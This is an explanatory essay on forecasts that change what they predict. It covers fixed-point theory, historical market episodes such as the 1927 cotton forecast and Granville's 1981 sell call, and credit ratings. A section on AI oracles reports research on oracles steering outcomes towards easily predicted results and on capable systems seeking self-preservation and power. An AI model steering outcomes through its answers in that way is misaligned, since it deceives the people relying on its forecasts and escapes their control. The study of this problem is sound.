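# What economists learned about forecasts that move markets, and what it implies for AI oracles

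## How can a forecast change what it forecasts?

Prices, elections, traffic and bank failures result from what people do, and those people often see a forecast before the event happens. Some of them act on the forecast, which changes the outcome. Economists have studied this problem since the 1920s and sociologists since the 1940s, and machine-learning researchers gave it their own name in 2020. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because one long-standing proposal for making AI safe is to build systems that only answer questions, and a great many people might act on the answers.

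### Private and public forecasts

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts from public ones. The people whose behaviour decides the outcome can see a public forecast but not a private one, so a private forecast doesn't affect what they do. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the effect of publication with a response function, R. If a forecaster announces p, then R(p) is the resulting outcome or, for a yes-or-no event, its resulting probability. R is a flat line for an eclipse, which no announcement can affect, but it usually slopes when people are involved.

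A forecast can make the event it predicts more likely or less likely, as two invented examples show. Suppose a bank's chance of failing this month is R(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p when a respected forecaster says it is p, because a higher forecast leads more depositors to withdraw their money. Suppose also that a road's chance of jamming tomorrow is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p when the forecast is p, because drivers who expect a jam take another route. In both examples, assume that people who have heard no forecast behave as if it were zero.

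| Forecast announced | Chance that the bank fails | Chance that the road jams |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 80% |
| 25% | 25% | 65% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 58% | 32% |
| 100% | 70% | 20% |

The bank's line rises because forecasts of its failure are self-fulfilling, meaning that they help to bring about what they predict. Announcing an 80% chance of failure raises the actual chance from 10% to 58%. The forecast is still too high, but the announcement accounts for most of the risk the bank now faces. The road's line falls because forecasts of a jam are self-defeating. If a forecaster privately and correctly puts the chance of a jam at 80%, publishing that number cuts it to 32%.

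Each line also has one forecast that remains correct after publication, 25% for the bank and 50% for the road. Such a forecast satisfies R(p) = p and is called a fixed point of the response function. Real response functions may not be straight lines, in which case they can have several fixed points.

### How a forecast reaches the outcome

A forecast has no effect until somebody relies on it. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) list reasons people rely on forecasts, several of which have little to do with evidence: the forecaster has an impressive reputation, the forecast is agreeable, other people already rely on it, or no other forecast is available. The forecast's effect then depends on what the people who believe it control.

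Most simply, a forecast can lead people to change their plans. Drivers choose another road to avoid predicted traffic, and Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that election forecasts affect how many people vote. Forecasts affect market prices unusually directly, because people who read the forecasts set the prices by trading. House prices can respond in the same way. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites the property company Zillow, whose published estimates affect what houses sell for.

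Officials and institutions change policy in response to forecasts. Climate forecasts shape the policies that affect the future climate, and police departments send patrols to the places where a model predicts crime. Whether a crime forecast is self-defeating or self-fulfilling can depend on how crime is measured. The patrols may deter crime, which would make the forecast self-defeating. But as King and Mertens point out, more patrols also record more of the crime that occurs, so the same forecast can be self-fulfilling in the police statistics.

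Finally, each person guesses how the others will react. A depositor who thinks a bank is sound still has good reason to withdraw if other depositors are about to. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) models two types of people, "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank runs are typical of a population of trackers, and traffic jams are typical of a population of hermits. Trackers tend to make the response function rise, and hermits tend to make it fall. A public forecast has particular force here because people can use it to predict both the event and the behaviour of everyone else who saw it.

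### From Morgenstern to performative prediction

In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern published the first full statement of the problem, a book arguing that economic forecasting, as forecasters then practised it, was impossible in principle. As Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers*, a history of early American forecasters, Morgenstern held that any widely accepted forecast provokes "reactions which doom it to failure". He illustrated the problem with Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes, in which each man must guess what the other will guess. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. Moriarty can foresee that too, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem became worse with more than two people.

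Public forecasts do provoke reactions, but the argument's conclusion does not follow. The reactions need not make the forecast wrong, as the bank shows, and even where they push against it, a correct public forecast may exist. Suppose the road's forecaster publishes 80%, sees that the chance is now 32%, publishes that, and keeps correcting. The reactions never end, but the figures (80, 32, 61, 44 and so on) converge on 50. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. Morgenstern's own example is harder. Holmes and Moriarty want opposite things, so any definite forecast of where Holmes will get off will be wrong if both men believe it. Morgenstern used the example again in the 1944 book with John von Neumann that founded game theory, and regarded that book as an outgrowth of the one on forecasting.

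The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the rising line its lasting name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He describes a fictitious bank in 1932 that is solvent and well run but collapses within days because depositors come to believe a rumour that it is insolvent. Halley's comet is his contrasting example, since its orbit is not affected by predictions of its return. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false and becomes true through the behaviour it evokes. Here the term is used more broadly, for any forecast that helps to bring about what it predicts. Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote but does not pursue it.

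The bank is a parable, but Merton's main application was real. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers, saying they were strikebreakers. This exclusion left many Black workers with few job options except replacing strikers. As evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black members. This evidence is suggestive, though other things may also have changed in those industries.

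An experiment can separate the effect of a forecast from whatever justified it. King and Mertens describe the best-known attempt, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains, but they had picked about a fifth of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more on an IQ test than the rest. The forecast contained no information about the pupils, so the teachers' expectations are the natural explanation for the difference. Later reviewers have warned against overstating the size of such effects.

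Machine learning came to the subject late because its standard theory assumes that data come from a source the model cannot affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) dropped that assumption and named the resulting problem. A prediction is performative if issuing it changes the outcomes used to judge it. The paper's opening example is a bank that rates an applicant as likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Morgenstern had worried about one central forecast of the whole economy, whereas here a model makes separate predictions about thousands of people, and the effects add up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that such a model can achieve low error either by learning existing patterns or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

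### AI oracles

An AI oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined oracles as a partial answer to the problem that an AI system much more capable than people would have great power to direct the future and might have flawed goals. A general solution had proved considerably harder than expected. An oracle leaves the acting to people, who can question a strange answer before acting on it. Even so, the paper identified considerable difficulties in controlling a system this limited.

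A current version of the proposal comes from LawZero, a research organisation led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start from the argument that nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gain power. They therefore want a predictor with no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They rely on the distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and making predictions to influence what happens.

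An oracle may affect the world through its answers. Rubi and Johannes, who wrote on the Alignment Forum as part of an AI safety training programme, give the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted. Either answer would be correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle should give, yet investors' fortunes depend on the choice. Rubi and Johannes add that rewarding an oracle for accuracy in training gives it an incentive to push events towards whatever is easiest to predict.

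This problem gets worse as people trust the forecaster more, and people come to trust forecasters that are accurate. When few people believe a mediocre forecaster, its response function is nearly flat, meaning that the outcome barely changes with the forecast, so its answers can do little harm. The response function would be much steeper for an oracle with a long record of being right.

### Calibration and the Brier score

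Whether rewarding accuracy is safe depends on how we measure accuracy. A common requirement is calibration, which means that events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is necessary for a good forecaster but not sufficient. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

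A scoring rule instead gives each forecast a score based on what happened. The Brier score, also called the quadratic score, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Consider a forecaster who believes that the true chance is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and so does reporting 50%. In general, if the forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected score is

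q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for reporting something other than one's belief, and it is zero when p = q. The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster can't change. Reporting one's true belief therefore gives the best expected score, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

The argument assumes that q doesn't change when p does, which is true of a private forecast. When the forecast is public, q becomes R(p), so changing the announcement changes q as well as p, and the proof that honesty is the best strategy no longer holds.

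Calibration is easier to maintain after publication, but it is less informative than one might hope. If a forecaster announces a 25% chance of failure for each of a hundred banks like the one in the table, about 25 fail, where about 10 would have failed without the forecasts. If a forecaster publishes a 50% chance of a jam for each of a hundred such roads, about 50 jam, where 80 would have done so otherwise. Both records are perfectly calibrated, although the first set of forecasts caused about 15 bank failures and the second prevented about 30 jams. Perdomo proves a related, more general result, that forecasts can meet a very demanding standard of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

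### When influence does harm

It is still desirable for forecasts to have influence, because people ask for them so that they can act on them. Perdomo calls the effect "a feature, not a bug". For example, a storm warning fails if nobody moves out of the way, even if it is accurate.

In medicine, a forecast's accuracy can be a poor measure of the good it does. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of clinical model. One predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital after discharge. Staff give the high-risk patients extra follow-up care, which keeps some of them well and so makes the forecast wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the forecast, so the second model looks better on the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy.

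In the second case, the record also won't show a mistake, even if the patient could have recovered. King and Mertens see this as the distinctive fault of self-fulfilling forecasts, which produce no error signal to prompt a correction by users or by the system itself. A self-defeating forecast at least produces a visible error that someone can investigate, though they may wrongly conclude that the warning was unnecessary.

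Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that a forecast can influence its outcome, but objects to an oracle choosing among several answers that could each prove correct. For example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A confident answer would bring in money and effort and a bleak one would drive them away, so either could prove correct. By giving one of them, the oracle makes a decision about her company on grounds that her question did not supply.

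## What happened when influential forecasts moved markets?

Financial markets are a good place to look for the effects of forecasts because prices register people's reactions within hours. But when a crash follows a forecast, it is hard to tell whether the forecaster foresaw the crash or caused it.

### The cotton forecast of 1927

In September 1927 the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), ended its monthly cotton report with a price forecast. If the crop was as large as the bureau estimated, and if supply affected price as it had in the past, it was "likely that prices will decline the next few months". According to Time magazine, these words caused a near-panic on the cotton exchanges.

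The price of cotton did fall. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Monthly Review of Credit and Business Conditions* (1927), raw cotton rose from between 17 and 18 cents a pound on 1 August to over 23 cents on 8 September, then lost about three cents by the end of the month. That drop amounted to about $15 on a standard bale, or roughly $190 million on the crop the USDA expected.

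Members of Congress blamed the forecast, held hearings, and in 1929 passed a law that banned predictions of cotton prices from all government publications. Title 12 of the U.S. Code still contains the penalties for an official who published one: a fine of $500 to $5,000, or up to five years in prison.

The law still let the department estimate the size of the crop, although those estimates also moved prices. According to an October 1926 news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past (1926), cotton fell by $4 a bale, to its lowest price in five years, after the USDA raised its crop estimate by 717,000 bales. Stine (1928), in *Progress in Price Analysis and an Appraisal of Success in Price Forecasting*, calculated that an extra two million bales in the 1927–28 season would have lowered the price from 26 cents to nearly 22. A trader who knew that relationship could use the government's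 crop estimate to make the kind of price forecast the law prohibited.

Whether the forecast caused the fall is less clear than Congress supposed. The near-panic is good evidence that traders reacted to the forecast. But the bureau had already indicated the same thing in its August report, and cotton did not peak until 8 September. The Federal Reserve's figures give only the total decline since that peak, so they don't show how much came before the September statement. Speculators had also pushed the price up a long way. Stine, who worked at the bureau, notes that they had traded the entire crop many times over in August and September, at prices considerably above the probable average for the year. The forecast probably set off a wave of selling in a market that was likely to fall anyway.

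During the ban, USDA economists kept forecasting cotton prices every month without publishing the results, which gave researchers a long series of private forecasts to study (USDA Economic Research Service, *U.S. Cotton Prices and the World Cotton Market*). Townsend (1987), in *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals*, compared the forecasts made before each crop year since 1964 with prices on the futures market, where traders agree on a price for later delivery. The two were about equally accurate. By late summer the USDA's forecasts may have been slightly better, perhaps because futures traders were not trying to predict the average price farmers would receive over the season.

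These forecasts were private, so influence on the market cannot explain their accuracy. Townsend also concluded that publishing them would have given traders little new information. If that was also true in 1927, the information in the forecast does not easily explain the panic. Traders may have reacted to the government's authority, or to the likelihood that other traders would react. However, the comparison starts 37 years after the panic, and futures traders may have become better informed by then.

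Congress repealed the ban in 2008. Skelly and MacDonald report in *USDA's Cotton Price Forecasts* that the department published its first cotton price forecast in 79 years that June, and that the midpoint of its forecast range fell from 65 cents a pound to 46 cents by December. A government forecast had again preceded a collapse in the cotton market, but this time a worldwide recession was an obvious explanation. Skelly and MacDonald, who worked at the department, say the forecasts lagged behind events.

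### A warning that farmers ignored

The bureau had much less effect on farmers than on traders. In its outlook report for 1926, it warned cotton growers not to plant more, because even with the previous year's acreage, a better-than-average yield could push the price too low for many of them to profit. Farmers added a million acres anyway. According to Stine, the crop was worth $450 million less than the one before. The extra acres did not cause all of that loss, since the yield also depends on the weather.

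The bureau wanted this forecast to be self-defeating, but it came true because farmers did not respond. Each farmer had little reason to, since one farm is too small to affect the price of cotton. A grower who cut back would bear the whole cost and receive almost none of the benefit, while a grower who expected everyone else to heed the warning had a reason to plant more. Stine adds that cotton farmers tended to decide how much to plant based on the price of their last crop.

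The following year the bureau suggested cutting acreage by 30%, and farmers cut it by 14.6%. Stine attributed the cut to the low prices farmers had just received, which would have led them to plant less even without the bureau's advice.

### Foresight or influence?

The same ambiguity affects a forecaster's whole track record. Stine reports that about 87% of the bureau's direct price forecasts since September 1924 had been correct, and he treats the figure as a sign of skill. It may well have been, but the percentage would also have been high if the forecasts themselves had moved prices in the predicted direction.

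A little algebra shows how complete the ambiguity can be. Write a bank's response function as R(p) = s + bp, where s is its chance of failing without a published forecast and b is the strength of the forecast's influence (0.1 and 0.6 in the earlier example). Now suppose a researcher collects forecasts for many banks, some weaker than others, and plots how often they failed against the forecasts. The slope of the best-fitting line will be

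slope = b + Cov(s, p) / Var(p).

The first term is influence, and the second is foresight, meaning how closely the forecasts followed risks that already existed. The researcher sees only their total, which is always 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, because failures then rise one for one with the forecast. Influence might account for 0.6 of the total and foresight for 0.4, or foresight might account for all of it. The researcher can't work out the split from calibrated forecasts and outcomes alone, however many there are.

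Separating the two requires forecasts that differ for reasons unrelated to s. Rosenthal and Jacobson did this in their school experiment by choosing the "promising" pupils at random. Market forecasters do not publish at random, so economists usually begin with an event study, which examines the timing of the reaction.

An event study compares what a share price did when some news came out with what it would normally have done. The researcher first uses earlier data to estimate how the share moves with the market:

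normal return = α + β × market return.

Here α is the share's average return when the market is flat and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return. If a share has α = 0 and β = 1.2, and it falls by 3% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is −3% − 1.2%, or −4.2%. The researcher then checks whether a move of that size is unusual for the share, and ideally averages over many similar announcements so that unrelated news cancels out.

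Comparing a stock's return with the market's when a forecast appears can establish that the price moved and by how much, but not why. Traders may have learned something true about the company, or they may have sold because they expected others to sell. A later reversal suggests that the forecast contained little information. A lasting price change is weaker evidence that the forecast was informative, since a self-fulfilling forecast can also have lasting effects. The method is especially unreliable for forecasts about the whole market, because the forecast may have changed the market return used as the benchmark.

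### Joseph Granville's sell call

The most famous forecast of that kind came from Joseph Granville, a showman who published a stock market newsletter from Florida. He had some 13,000 followers, according to Kadzis, in *What makes stock whiz tick*, a New York Daily News profile. On Tuesday 6 January 1981, his newsletter advised subscribers to buy aggressively. At 6:30 that evening, 30 of his employees began telephoning clients who paid for an "early warning" service and telling them to sell everything.

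McKibben's *Bull Market by the Horns*, a Harvard Crimson article from the time, describes the next morning. So many sell orders came in that about 100 stocks could not open for trading, and IBM did not start trading until two in the afternoon. The Dow Jones average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 2.4% on what was then the busiest day in the exchange's history. *Tuesday January 13, 1981* (1981), an online almanac page, gives daily figures for the following week.

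| Date in January 1981 | Dow at close | Change | Shares traded (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 (call in the evening) | 1,004.69 | +12.03 | 67.4 |
| Wednesday 7 | 980.89 | −23.80 | 92.9 |
| Thursday 8 | 965.70 | −15.19 | 55.4 |
| Friday 9 | 968.69 | +2.99 | 50.2 |
| Monday 12 | 968.77 | +0.08 | 48.8 |
| Tuesday 13 | 965.10 | −3.67 | 40.9 |

The sell-off had at least one other possible explanation. The Atlanta Constitution's *Reeling Dow Falls Another 15.19* (1981) also reports that the Federal Reserve drained money from the banking system that Wednesday, which put upward pressure on interest rates. Higher interest rates tend to lower share prices. The Dow had also risen by more than 40 points in the first three trading days of the year, so some investors may have been ready to take profits.

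Even so, the evidence that Granville caused Wednesday's fall is about as strong as a single episode can provide. The sell orders had piled up before the market opened, while the Federal Reserve normally traded later in the day. Granville had also reversed himself within hours, telling one set of customers to buy and then another to sell, with no major economic news in between that would explain a record rush to sell.

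Granville was less successful at predicting the market. He told reporters that week that the Dow would lose at least another 100 points in the coming weeks. According to the obituary *Joseph Granville, Stock Market Prognosticator* (2013), it instead stayed almost level for several days and then rebounded, before falling by more than 20% over the next 15 months. The burst of selling in January is a poor explanation for a decline spread over more than a year. The decline is also weak support for Granville's forecast, though his admirers could count it in his favour, because a forecaster who predicts a fall without sticking to a date will usually be right eventually.

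McKibben worried about how the call might affect Granville's next one. Granville now had a reputation for moving the market, so even investors who thought he was a joker would have to follow his advice or lose money when others followed it. Their trades could make his forecasts come true, which would improve his track record and give later calls more influence.

The loop did not last for Granville. According to Newsday's *Stock analyst Joseph Granville dies at 90*, he predicted losses in 1982 and again in 1995, and stocks rallied both times. His followers could move prices for a day or two, but they could not hold them down while other investors saw reasons to buy. *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (Graham and Harvey, 1997) examined 326 newsletter strategies from 1983 to 1995 and found no sign that newsletters like his, as a group, had special information about where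 the market was heading.

### A senator's letter and a bank's failure

Unlike a fall in share prices, which can reverse once the selling stops, a bank closure is usually permanent. On 26 June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer of New York wrote to regulators that IndyMac, a large mortgage lender in California, might fail unless they acted quickly, and he released the letter to the press. Depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next eleven business days, and on 11 July the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated IndyMac, shut it down. The agency's director said the run that followed the letter was the immediate cause of the closure. Schumer answered that the agency should have stopped the bank's reckless lending years earlier.

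The timing partly supports the director, but depositors had other reasons to worry. IndyMac had been losing money since 2007, and on 7 July it announced that it would stop most of its lending and dismiss about half its staff. The agency also had an interest in blaming somebody else. The Treasury Department's inspector general later found that an agency official had allowed IndyMac to backdate an injection of capital, which made the bank look healthier than it was.

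The inspector general's 2009 review of IndyMac's failure concluded that unsafe lending was the underlying cause and that the run affected the timing. The estimated cost to the government's deposit insurance fund, $10.7 billion, supports this view. It was about eight times what depositors had withdrawn, and a run of that size would not cause such a large loss at a sound bank. Unlike Merton's fictitious bank, IndyMac was probably close to failure already, and Schumer's letter was partly an accurate forecast and partly the reason the bank failed so soon.

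### Municipal bonds: moving investors but not the outcome

Meredith Whitney became famous as a bank analyst in October 2007, when she predicted that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend. Its shares fell sharply the next day, and it cut the dividend in January. In December 2010 she told the television programme *60 Minutes* that there could be 50 to 100 sizeable defaults, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, on bonds issued by American states, cities and counties. She said investors should start worrying about these defaults within the next 12 months.

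Investors pulled tens of billions of dollars out of municipal bond funds that winter, and bond prices fell. The withdrawals began in November, before Whitney's broadcast, when interest rates were rising and a federal subsidy for municipal borrowing was about to expire. The broadcast probably made them larger. Withdrawals reached a new weekly record in January, though by then several weeks of falling prices had also worried investors.

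Defaults in 2011 came to a few billion dollars, not the hundreds of billions forecast, and investors who kept their municipal bonds earned about 10% that year. A warning can fail because people act on it, and some officials may have cut spending because of the alarm. But this could hardly explain so large a gap, so the forecast was wrong rather than self-defeating.

Whitney's forecast had a large effect on bond prices but little effect on defaults. Anyone who believed her could sell shares in a bond fund the next morning, which lowered bond prices. But selling an existing bond takes no money from the city that issued it. Cities pay their debts mainly out of taxes and fees, and most of them borrow for long periods, so few had to find new lenders during the panic. IndyMac's depositors, by contrast, could withdraw the money that the bank needed to stay open.

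### Do credit ratings cause the trouble they report?

A credit rating is a forecast that can affect markets both by informing investors and by triggering rules in regulations and contracts. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A lower grade can raise the borrower's costs even if investors learn nothing from it. Some funds are not allowed to hold bonds below a certain grade, and some contracts require a borrower to hand over more collateral after a downgrade. When the agencies downgraded the insurer AIG on 15 September 2008, the company faced demands for more than $10 billion in extra collateral that it did not have, and the Federal Reserve rescued it the next day.

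Event studies have long found that share prices fall when a credit rating agency announces a downgrade, and that they respond much less to upgrades. A downgrade may give investors accurate bad news, so these price falls don't show that downgrades are self-fulfilling. Downgraded companies also default more often, but they would do so even if the agencies had only observed their decline. To isolate the effect of the ratings themselves, economists have looked for rating changes unrelated to changes in the companies.

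In April 1982, Moody's began dividing its broad grades into finer ones, so that a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3 overnight without any change in the company itself. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that bond prices rose for companies placed at the top of their old grade and fell for those at the bottom, which shows that investors treated the ratings as information about default risk. Share prices moved the other way, and the total value of the companies did not noticeably change. The new grades therefore appear to have redistributed value between shareholders and lenders.

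Another change let economists separate the effect of ratings' official use from the effect of the information in them. In 2003 the US securities regulator gave official status to the ratings of DBRS, a Canadian agency. These ratings were already public, so investors learned nothing new about any borrower. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that borrowing costs then moved in the direction of the DBRS ratings. A DBRS rating one step better than the other agencies' ratings lowered a company's borrowing cost by about 0.39 percentage points. This is direct evidence of influence, because only the official use of the forecasts had changed.

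In *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (2017), Almeida, Cunha and colleagues tested whether ratings affect what companies do. Agencies seldom rate a company above its own government. Because of this ceiling, when they downgrade a government, they often downgrade the country's strongest companies too, even if those companies are no weaker than before. The researchers compared these companies with similar ones whose ratings were already slightly lower, so the ceiling did not affect them. The companies that hit the ceiling cut their investment and borrowing by more.

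Downgrades can therefore cause part of the harm they predict. They raise borrowing costs and reduce investment, which weakens the company. These studies do not show that downgrades commonly push companies into default. That danger is clearest for companies like AIG, whose contracts triggered immediate demands for cash after a downgrade.

### A scenario that was not a prediction

A text may be able to move prices without making a forecast. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, AI has replaced office workers so quickly that US unemployment has passed 10% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. The firm called it a scenario, not a prediction, and gave no probability for it.

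US shares fell the next day, with the S&P 500 down about 1%. Several companies that the memo named as victims of AI, including DoorDash, American Express and Blackstone, fell much further. Many commentators blamed the memo, but there was other news. Over the weekend, President Trump had announced a higher global tariff after the Supreme Court struck down many of his earlier ones. IBM shares fell about 13% on Monday after the AI company Anthropic described how its models could modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many IBM customers still use. Investors had also spent several weeks selling shares of companies that AI might harm.

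The differences between companies are more informative than the market's overall fall. A tariff should hurt importers more than a card company or a food delivery service, so tariffs do not easily explain why the named companies did so badly. A careful event study would compare them with close competitors that the memo left out. If the named companies and their competitors fell equally, a general fear of AI would be the better explanation. If the named companies fell further, the memo itself probably had an effect.

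Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Its analysts pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were rising. They also argued that businesses would adopt AI more slowly than the memo assumed, and that the cost of computing would limit how many workers it was worth replacing. These arguments concern whether the scenario will come true, and they could all be right even if the memo did move prices in February. Investors could have found most of the memo's information elsewhere. If the memo had an effect, it was probably because it drew many investors' attention to the same fear on the same weekend, and each could see that the others were reading it too.

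## Can a public forecast still come true once people react to it?

A forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for their reactions before publishing. Two proofs from 1954 show that there is usually a number that stays correct after everyone has reacted to it, although Morgenstern had thought that allowing for reactions was hopeless. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon studied elections, in which a published poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the one behind (an underdog effect).

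### The 1954 theorem

The result rests on two assumptions. The outcome must be bounded, meaning it has a lowest and a highest possible value, such as 0% and 100% of the vote. The response function R must also be continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast produces only a tiny change in the outcome. If both hold, at least one forecast p satisfies R(p) = p.

Simon's argument for this, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell, uses a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point at which forecast and outcome are equal. R starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal, because the diagonal is at the bottom of the square there, and ends at the right edge on or below it, because the diagonal is at the top there. If R has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal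 at some point, and the forecast at that point is correct.

To put the same argument in algebra, let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. Since every outcome is between 0 and 1, g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. If R is continuous, so is g, so g must equal 0 for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. At that p, the outcome equals the forecast.

Many forecasts consist of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties, so there is no single line to draw. For these, the 1954 papers used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Each possible forecast can be treated as a point in a solid region with no holes or dents, such as a disc or a ball, including its edge. If R is continuous and maps every point to a point in the same region, it leaves at least one point where it is.

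The result can fail if the outcome has no bound. If a share always ended a dollar above whatever price the forecaster announced, no announcement would be right. But buyers have limited money, which limits the price, and most other outcomes have limits too, so continuity is the more worrying assumption.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote with no forecast or with a forecast of a tie. Each point above 50% in the forecast lowers her vote by 1.5 points, because some of her supporters stay at home, and each point below 50% raises it by 1.5. If a pollster publishes 52%, which would have been accurate if kept private, her vote falls to 49% and she loses. If the pollster publishes 50.8% instead, she gets 50.8% and wins.

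The pollster can find 50.8 by solving R(p) = p beforehand, and then needs to publish only once. Publishing one forecast after another and correcting each would not work, because the sequence would go 52, 49, 53.5, 46.75, moving further from 50.8 every time. The philosopher Roger Buck had assumed that the theorem needs such a sequence to converge, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake.

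### A crop forecast

In the market that Grunberg and Modigliani studied, the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be. A simple version has farmers who must plant before they know what their crop will sell for. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and farmers produce 0.8 times the price they expect. If they believe an announced price P, then

R(P) = 100 − 0.8P.

Suppose the farmers expect a price of 70 when there is no forecast. They produce 56, and the price is 44. A forecaster who understands this market and keeps her forecast private can correctly predict 44. But if she publishes 44 and the farmers believe her, they produce only 35.2 and the price rises to 64.8. To find a forecast that will still be right after the farmers react to it, she solves P = 100 − 0.8P, which gives P = 100/1.8, or about 55.6.

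| Price farmers expect | Output | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (no forecast) | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| 44 (announced) | 35.2 | 64.8 |
| 55.6 (announced) | 44.4 | 55.6 |

The correct public forecast raises the price from 44 to 55.6, which benefits the farmers at their customers' expense.

### What the forecaster has to know

According to Palacio-Vera, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". On this view, anyone who can predict a market in private can also predict it in public. Palacio-Vera objects that a public forecaster needs to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find this out.

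The crop market shows how much belief matters. Suppose farmers give the announced price a weight of w and their own expectation of 70 a weight of 1 − w. The response function becomes

R(P) = 100 − 0.8[wP + 70(1 − w)],

and the correct forecast is

P = (44 + 56w) / (1 + 0.8w).

This gives 55.6 if the farmers believe the forecast completely (w = 1), 51.4 if they give it half weight (w = 0.5) and 44 if they ignore it (w = 0). If the forecaster assumes complete belief and publishes 55.6, but the farmers give it only half weight, the price will be 49.8. The error may then lower w, which changes the correct forecast for the following year.

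The US Bureau of Agricultural Economics was in roughly this position in the 1920s. Its economists understood how the size of the cotton crop affected the price much better than they understood how growers would respond to the bureau's advice.

*Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting* (Rothschild, 1964) examined what happens in a farm market when the public forecast is slightly off. By Palacio-Vera's account, the price then never reaches its equilibrium, even if farmers only partly believe the forecast. In the crop example, a fully trusted forecaster who announces 60 every year will get a price of 52 every year. The forecast is 4.4 above equilibrium, while the price is only 3.6 below it. The exact result no longer holds when knowledge of R is imperfect, but a forecaster who is nearly right about R can still publish a nearly correct forecast.

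People can also learn from their own mistakes, which makes the forecaster's task easier. In Palacio-Vera's model, they shift their expectations part of the way towards the actual outcome. If the farmers shift halfway each year, those who expected 70 and got 44 will expect 57 next time. The price will then be 54.4, and 55.4 the year after. The price approaches 55.6 even if nobody listens to the forecaster, so she can safely give 55.6 as a long-run forecast without knowing w.

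This works when enough people are hermits, like farmers who plant less because they expect others to plant more. It fails when everyone is a tracker, like depositors in a bank run, because expectations then don't return to any particular outcome. In that case, Palacio-Vera finds that a public forecast comes true only if people believe it fully. Even among hermits, the market has to settle before its equilibrium moves, and in farming a change in demand or costs could move it within a season or two.

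### When no forecast is right

The theorem can fail if people react abruptly. Suppose an epidemic is certain unless officials act, and their action always prevents it. They act only if the forecast chance of an epidemic is above 50%. The response function is then

R(p) = 100% if p is 50% or less, and 0% if p is more than 50%.

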